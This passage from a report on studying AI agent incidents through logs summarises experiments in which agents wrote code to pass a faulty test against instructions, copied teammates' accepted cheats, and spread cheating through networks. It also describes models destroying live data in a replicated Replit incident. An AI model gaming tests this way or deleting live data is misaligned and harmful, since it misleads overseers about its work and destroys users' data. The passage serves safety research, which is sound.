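The odds ratio also assumes that one agent's error does not cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

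When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the label. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But many agents copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

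A rejected attempt to cheat looks like a near-miss in which harm was avoided, but if other agents can read it, it may lead to more attempts, some of which could succeed. Researchers would need to record what each agent had seen of the others' work as well as what it did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was designed to cheat in every round and 64 others were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. A standard analysis would treat those final cheaters, about 57 agents, as independent events, although many were probably copying a neighbour. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

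Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted.

The spread of cheating was limited. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 percent, against 32 percent of those that had not), but the difference was much smaller when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

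The percentages may not apply to other work, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat, and all the tasks had the same kind of flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes what may be a real example, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a group of OpenAI agents via a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

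Vaid's checking procedure is a good example for log studies to follow. Software flagged possible cheating, then AI models blind to the experimental condition reviewed every flagged submission and a random 10 percent of the others. Adding some human checks would make the procedure stronger.

### Why the method is still worth trying

A company can learn something useful without a universal unit of exposure. If it compares one model's work in one product over a few weeks, it can find out whether that model makes dangerous errors more often after four hours of a session. If so, it could end sessions sooner or repeat the instructions. The result may not apply to the next model, but the company could rerun the analysis with the logs it already keeps.

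A random baseline is also one of the few ways to find errors that nobody noticed. Reading 2,000 segments takes work, but no number of complaints or public reports can replace it.

Agent researchers can also test causes in a way that driving researchers could not. ROGUE-AI, a system Wang and colleagues built to replicate incidents, creates two versions of each situation that differ only in the suspected cause. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1 percent without it. After each tool result, the researchers also tried adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced harm for all five models, but most of the harm still occurred with a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard.

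Researchers could use near-misses from logs in the same way. A replication measures how dangerous a situation is, and a random sample of logs can estimate how often it occurs. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the models destroyed live data in about half of the runs. If a log study found the same hazard in one of every 500 sessions, a company could expect to lose data in roughly one session in 1,000. It would then have good reason to separate its test database from the live one before it lost any data.
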